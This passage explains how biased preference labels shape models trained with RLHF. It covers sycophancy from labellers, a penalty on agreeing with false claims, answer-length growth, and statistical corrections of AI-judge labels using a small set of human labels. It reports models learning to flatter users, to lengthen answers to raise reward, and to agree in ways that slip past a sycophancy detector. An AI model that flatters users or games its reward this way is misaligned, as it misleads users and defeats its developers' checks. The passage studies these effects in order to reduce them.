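Labellers might prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's misconception and choose the answer that matches their own belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that this second cause should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, since the labeller and the user are the same person. They conjecture that such labels produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators, but they did not test this.

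The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't establish whether labellers favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. People labelled answers to their own prompts in both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, but only Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. A better test would have the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger label the same answers.

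If the conjecture is right, having someone else label the answers would be an easy improvement. It would help less with popular misconceptions, because that person may well believe them too.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

A developer who can't remove the bias from the labels can subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. This multiplies the agreeing answers' average weight, $m_1$, by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The share of agreeing answers stays at its original level when the reduced weight equals $m_0$:

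$$m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$$

Solving for $\lambda$, and allowing for cases that need no penalty, gives

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the main example, $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^\beta$, so the penalty is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405, at every level of pressure. This exactly cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. The developer would need a larger penalty to bring agreement below 30%.

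When scores vary more within each group, the right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure $\beta$. In the example with a few outstanding corrections, the right penalty is 0.83 at $\beta = 1$, 0.19 at $\beta = 2$ and zero at $\beta = 3$.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the original, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what it learned from the rest of the reward. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty for all false claims. This prevents sycophancy from increasing on average, but it could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

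The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it applies only where the user's claim is false. Agreement can be subtle, for example when an answer never endorses the claim but mentions only the evidence for it. Training makes the agreeing answers that the detector misses more common. If a detector in the main example misses one in five agreeing answers and makes no other mistakes, total agreement still rises from 30% to 50% at $\beta = 5$, compared with 76.5% without any penalty.

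Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) provide the closest evidence in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe on a reward model's internal state to score how sycophantic an answer was, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. To test the result, they asked a model for feedback on 300 poems and told it whether the user liked or disliked each one.

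Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the penalised reward. This shows that a usable detector is possible, but best-of-N selection doesn't change the language model. In full training, a model could learn forms of agreement that the probe doesn't recognise, or compensate in some other way, as happened with Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

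### Labels from AI judges

This algebra applies whether people or AI judges supplied the labels. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers roughly 80% of the time, which gives a reward gap of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If 30% of a model's original answers flatter the user, training on such labels at $\beta = 1$ raises the share to 63%. The human annotators in that study were roughly evenly divided, and training on evenly split labels would leave the share at 30%.

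Shapira and colleagues see their results as supporting feedback from written rules or AI oversight, which would avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But on this evidence, replacing human annotators with an AI judge helps only if the judge favours the unwanted feature less than they do.

### Growth in answer length

The covariance formula applies to length when $g$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Under weak optimisation pressure, average length changes by about $\beta$ times the covariance between length and reward. Answers therefore get longer whenever longer ones tend to score higher, whatever the reason.

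Singhal and colleagues measured this growth in 2023 by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference labels. The labels in one set, RLCD, recorded which of two prompts had produced each answer, rather than the judgement of a person or an AI. One of the two prompts might ask for an unhelpful reply.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens before training | After |
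|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | Votes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | Prompts used to write the answers | 63.1% | 59 | 94 |

The labels with the weakest preference for length produced the most growth in answer length. One reason is that the Stack answers were already close to the maximum length. Another is that the WebGPT reward model matched only 61.5% of the labels, but its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. If a reward model learns little besides length, it will rank answers mostly by length, even if the labels only slightly favoured longer answers. Strong optimisation can then make answers much longer.

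Singhal and colleagues also compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Training on Stack therefore also improved something other than length.

The researchers corrected the labels by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, but this worked on only one dataset, Stack. There, the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and an AI judge preferred them to the ordinary model's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, its scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

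Answers can also grow for reasons unrelated to preference labels. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training with automatically checkable rewards makes answers longer if longer ones are more often right, but that the formula used to update the model can also bias it towards certain lengths. The training data also affect length. One model's answers grew when it trained on two datasets together, but became much shorter when it trained on one of them alone.

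Researchers have also begun to measure these side effects during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. The equation has the same form as the covariance result above. In models trained with GRPO, its estimates closely tracked changes in features that the reward did not target. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help a developer tell whether longer answers come from the labels or from the training method, which need different corrections.

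## Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Most of the corrections above start from a known bias, such as a preference for length or flattery. A developer can also correct an AI judge without knowing its biases. People label a small random sample of the pairs, and the developer adjusts the judge's results by the average difference between the human labels and the judge's. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general method and proved that its confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplied the predictions.

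### A corrected win rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer model A's answers to model B's. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers A's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the same for the AI judge. The judge labels $N$ pairs, and people and the judge both label another $n$. The corrected win rate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i}_{\text{AI average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - \hat{Y}_j\right)}_{\text{average difference}}$$

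In an invented example, an AI judge prefers A on 62% of 10,000 pairs. On the 500 pairs that people also labelled, the judge prefers A on 63% and people on 55%, a difference of 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 54%.

The developer could have reported the 55% alone. The AI labels change this figure only because the judge picks A slightly more often on the 500 shared pairs than on the other 10,000. This suggests that the small sample happened to favour A, so the correction subtracts one percentage point.

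The method preserves any preference that the judge shares with people, which is an advantage over removing a suspected bias directly. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of summaries where people's quality scores rose strongly with length. Removing the judge's preference for length reduced the share of the best summaries that it found from 0.52 to 0.43.

### How much the AI labels help

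The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it is only as precise as the estimate of that bias. On any shared pair, the difference between the two labels is −1, 0 or 1, and its square is 1 exactly when they disagree. If $d$ is the share of disagreements, $b$ the average difference and $p$ the judge's win rate, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}}$$

With 10,000 AI labels, the first term is small. If the judge and people disagree on 24% of the shared pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 points, the same as for the 500 human labels alone, so the AI labels add no precision. If they disagree on 10%, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points.

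A tuned version avoids making things worse when the judge is poor. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{AI average on the large set} - \text{AI average on the shared pairs})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow people's. When the judge and people disagree on 24% of labels, the best value is about 0.5, which makes the corrected win rate 54.5%. The table applies the formulas to the example.

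| Disagreement on shared pairs | Standard error, basic | Standard error, tuned | Human labels that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | about 1,310 |
| 24% | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | about 670 |
| 32% | 2.6 points | 2.1 points | about 565 |

The last row is the most realistic for everyday chatbot answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in a public Chatbot Arena dataset, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 AI labels are worth about 65 extra human ones.

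*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) gives a general rule that the share of human labels a developer can save is the square of the correlation between human and AI labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the human labels, and 0.71 saves half. Dorner (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proves that no correction can save more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, as is usually the case when a developer tests a new leading model.

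Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes as known, only 41 to 49 per comparison, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits. Without correction, the 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent. With the tuned correction, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

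The corrected intervals, however, were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The correction therefore made the judges' results valid, but probably no more precise than the human votes alone. In theory, tuning should never do worse than ignoring the judge, but with so few human labels the tuning is uncertain.

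The judges' errors also depended on which models were being compared. GPT-4o-mini was much better at predicting votes between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash than between Claude and Qwen3, where it did little better than guessing. A correction measured on one pair of models may therefore be wrong for another.

### From a win rate to training

A single average correction is enough for a win rate but not for training data. If a judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones, the errors may cancel in the win rate but still train a model to write too much. One remedy is to correct the judge separately for many kinds of answer pair. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for groups defined by features such as length and model family, and for groups that nobody specified in advance. This reduced the judge's errors on both types of group and improved its predictions of human choices.

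*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* instead applies the correction to the training objective. Direct Preference Optimization trains a model by minimising a loss, a number that is low when the model favours the winner in each labelled pair. The corrected loss has the same structure as the corrected win rate:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large set}} - \left(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{shared}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{shared}}\right)$$

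The first term is the average loss with the AI labels. The bracket estimates how much those labels distort it, using pairs with both kinds of label. When the judge and the person agree, the two losses in the bracket cancel. When they disagree, the correction pushes the model towards the person's choice. Because the shared set is small, each disagreement in it is weighted as much as several pairs in the large set.

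The human-labelled answers may come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, for example if the developer reuses an old public dataset. The method then gives each shared pair a weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_1)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_2)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{human}}$ are the probabilities that the models behind the two datasets would write each answer. A pair that is typical of the AI-labelled data counts for more. If the AI-labelled data contain a kind of answer that almost never appears in the human-labelled data, the weights become huge and the correction unreliable.

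The main guarantee is an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one available. With $N$ AI labels, $n$ human labels and a disagreement rate of $\nu$, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\times(\text{error in the weights})$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the model is. The middle term usually matters most because human labels are scarce, and it shrinks as the judge improves. Cutting the disagreement rate from 40% to 10% halves the term, as would quadrupling the number of human labels.

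The proof assumes that human preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, that training can reach the best model, and that the two sets of answers overlap enough to keep the weights moderate. It also assumes bounded rewards, which matters in practice because the formula itself does not limit them. When the judge and the person disagree on a pair, the bracket equals the score gap that the trained model implies in favour of the person's choice. The corrected loss therefore keeps falling as that gap grows, so training can exaggerate the gap.

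A second method in the same paper directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the original model's, then corrects that estimate with human labels. It doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Its bound contains the product of two errors, one in the judge's preferences and one in the weights, so a small error in either reduces the effect of the other.

### Random errors in place of real biases

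In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated AI labels by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random. They then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. The table compares ordinary training on this mixture, corrected training on the same mixture, and training on correct labels only. The figures are win rates against a fixed set of answers that differs by task.

| Task | Source of the AI labels | Mixture, uncorrected | Mixture, corrected | All correct labels |
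|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 40% flipped | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 40% flipped | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 40% flipped | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Small Qwen3 model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 77% to 92% of the gap when the errors were random, but random errors don't favour long or flattering answers. It closed only 60% in the last row, where a small Qwen3 model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for people, so the errors could be systematic.

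None of the experiments combined real human labels with a real AI judge's labels. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the 20% of correct labels alone. This omission is serious because labels with 40% random errors contain very little information. By the rule for win rates, they would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 4%. Training a model is a different problem from estimating an average, but the correct labels alone may well have produced most of the improvement.

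The second method had less consistent results. In a summary-writing test where one AI model acted as the judge and another stood in for the human, it raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, and to 82.4% when the researchers gave the "human" labels extra weight. When the models wrote with more randomness, a different training method without correction had a win rate of 74.6%, higher than both corrected versions (67.8% and 73.1%). The choice of training algorithm can therefore matter as much as the correction.

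### Sending selected pairs to people

When pairs are sampled at random for people to label, many of them are pairs that the judge would have got right. The alternative is routing, in which a developer chooses the pairs that people label and leaves the rest to the judge. Miranda and colleagues developed a routing method in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), using the human and AI labels in MultiPref.

Their predictor estimates how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given combination of human and AI labels, not whether the judge is wrong about a particular pair. The researchers trained the predictor on examples of such combinations, then used it to search for the one with the highest predicted performance. The pairs that gained most from human labels included those with moderately complex requests or moderate safety concerns. This may be because AI judges handle the simple cases well,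 while people also struggle with the hardest ones.

The selected mix of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. But the predictor is trained to raise a reward model's test performance, so it will send people the pairs where the judge is most biased only if correcting those labels raises that performance.

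In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for likely mistakes more directly. They have GPT-4o label all the pairs and train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. They keep the labels with the strongest agreement, reverse those with the strongest disagreement, and have people label some of the doubtful pairs in between. They train a new reward model on the cleaned labels, with each human label repeated four times so that it isn't swamped, and start the process again.

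They tested this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. People supplied 6% of the labels for HH-RLHF and 7% for TL;DR. The table shows how often the final model beat one without preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
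| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In the experiment where a few well-chosen human labels seemed to beat a full set, some of the "human" labels were not people's original choices. Xu and colleagues had trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in every comparison. The 6–7% of labels therefore drew on information from the full human dataset, which a developer starting without labels wouldn't have. Labels cleaned by one reward model are also easier for another reward model to recover.

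Selecting pairs this way can miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o nearly always favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same and will agree with GPT-4o's labels on those pairs. The labels will then look safe, and people will check almost none of them. Xu and colleagues do have people check a small sample of the apparently safe labels, under 0.1% of the data, but this is meant to catch a judge that has badly misunderstood the task.

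*CropReward* (2026), a study of how people prefer photographs to be cropped, avoids some of this risk. Five AI judges vote on each pair, and then people label it without seeing the votes. Two people label the pair if the judges are unanimous. Four do if four judges agree, or if three agree and the other two differ from each other, and six do if the vote is closer. The people's labels are final. Having people label every pair costs more, but it can expose errors that all five judges share.

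### Measuring bias on selected pairs

A developer who selects pairs for human labelling, rather than sampling them uniformly at random, needs to adjust the basic estimator. Suppose an AI judge favours model A by 20 points too much on 1,000 difficult pairs and by 2 points too much on 9,000 easy ones. Its average bias is 3.8 points. If 400 of 500 human labels go to difficult pairs, the unweighted average difference between the AI and human labels is 16.4 points, and subtracting it would make A's score 12.6 points too low.

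The remedy is to choose each pair with a known probability and divide its difference by that probability. In the example, this brings the expected correction back to 3.8 points. Every kind of pair needs some chance of being chosen, including those where the judge seems reliable. Most estimators assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), but newer ones allow a developer to choose pairs based on earlier labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) designs the sampling plan and the estimator together for a fixed budget.

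### Whose preferences the correction restores

Correction and routing both treat the hired annotators' labels as the truth. The 54% in the first example estimates what those annotators would have chosen on average. If they favour long answers or agreement with the user, that preference remains in the corrected figure, however precise the estimate is. The same AI labels could produce a different corrected win rate if the human labels came from experts instead of crowd workers, or from annotators in a different country.

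A developer can calculate a separate correction for each group, but each correction is then based on fewer labels. At 10% disagreement, splitting the 500 human labels between two groups would raise the standard error of each correction from about 1.5 to 2.0 points. Small groups might have too few labels for a useful correction.

Human labels are also a poor standard if the annotators are guessing what another group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats people and language models as two imperfect ways to estimate a group's average view. A model can estimate it better than people outside the group, especially for broad groups that its training data cover well. People are still better for close-knit groups that the model represents poorly or stereotypes.

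Combining several groups' labels in one reward model can also give it contradictory preferences to learn from. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on contradictory preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as text format. Correcting labels to reflect several groups' preferences therefore requires telling the model whose preference each label records.

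Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, do this by attaching a profile of a person to every comparison. A small Qwen3 model predicts each person's choices, and the researchers decide which predictions to replace with true labels. They estimate the likely error in each prediction by comparing it with the average prediction of three larger models. The priority of a comparison is then roughly

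$$\text{expected error} \times \text{group weight} \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $U$ measures how accurately the current labels represent that person, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ is 1, the last factor is always 1, so only the first two affect the person's priority. In the main experiments with unequal priorities, $\rho$ was −5, so a person with a $U$ of 0.77 received about 1.6 times the priority of someone with 0.87, other things being equal. The developer can also increase the weight of a chosen group.

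With true labels for 20% of comparisons, average $U$ across four regional datasets rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.85 when the researchers chose those comparisons at random. For the worst-represented tenth of people, it rose from about 0.77 to 0.87. Training models on these labels improved their predictions of people's choices 75–86% as much as a full set of true labels would have.

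These people were mostly invented personas with synthetic preferences, so the study doesn't show that the method would represent real communities equally well. The method also relies on the three larger models to detect errors. If they all reproduce the same stereotype as the small model, the affected comparisons will receive low priority.

Changing the priorities affected the trained models much less than the labels. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of people and setting $\rho$ to −5 raised that group's average $U$ in the labelled data by 3.7 to 4.1 points out of 100. But across four settings of the priorities on two of the datasets, no measure of how well the trained models predicted those people's choices varied by more than 0.13 points.
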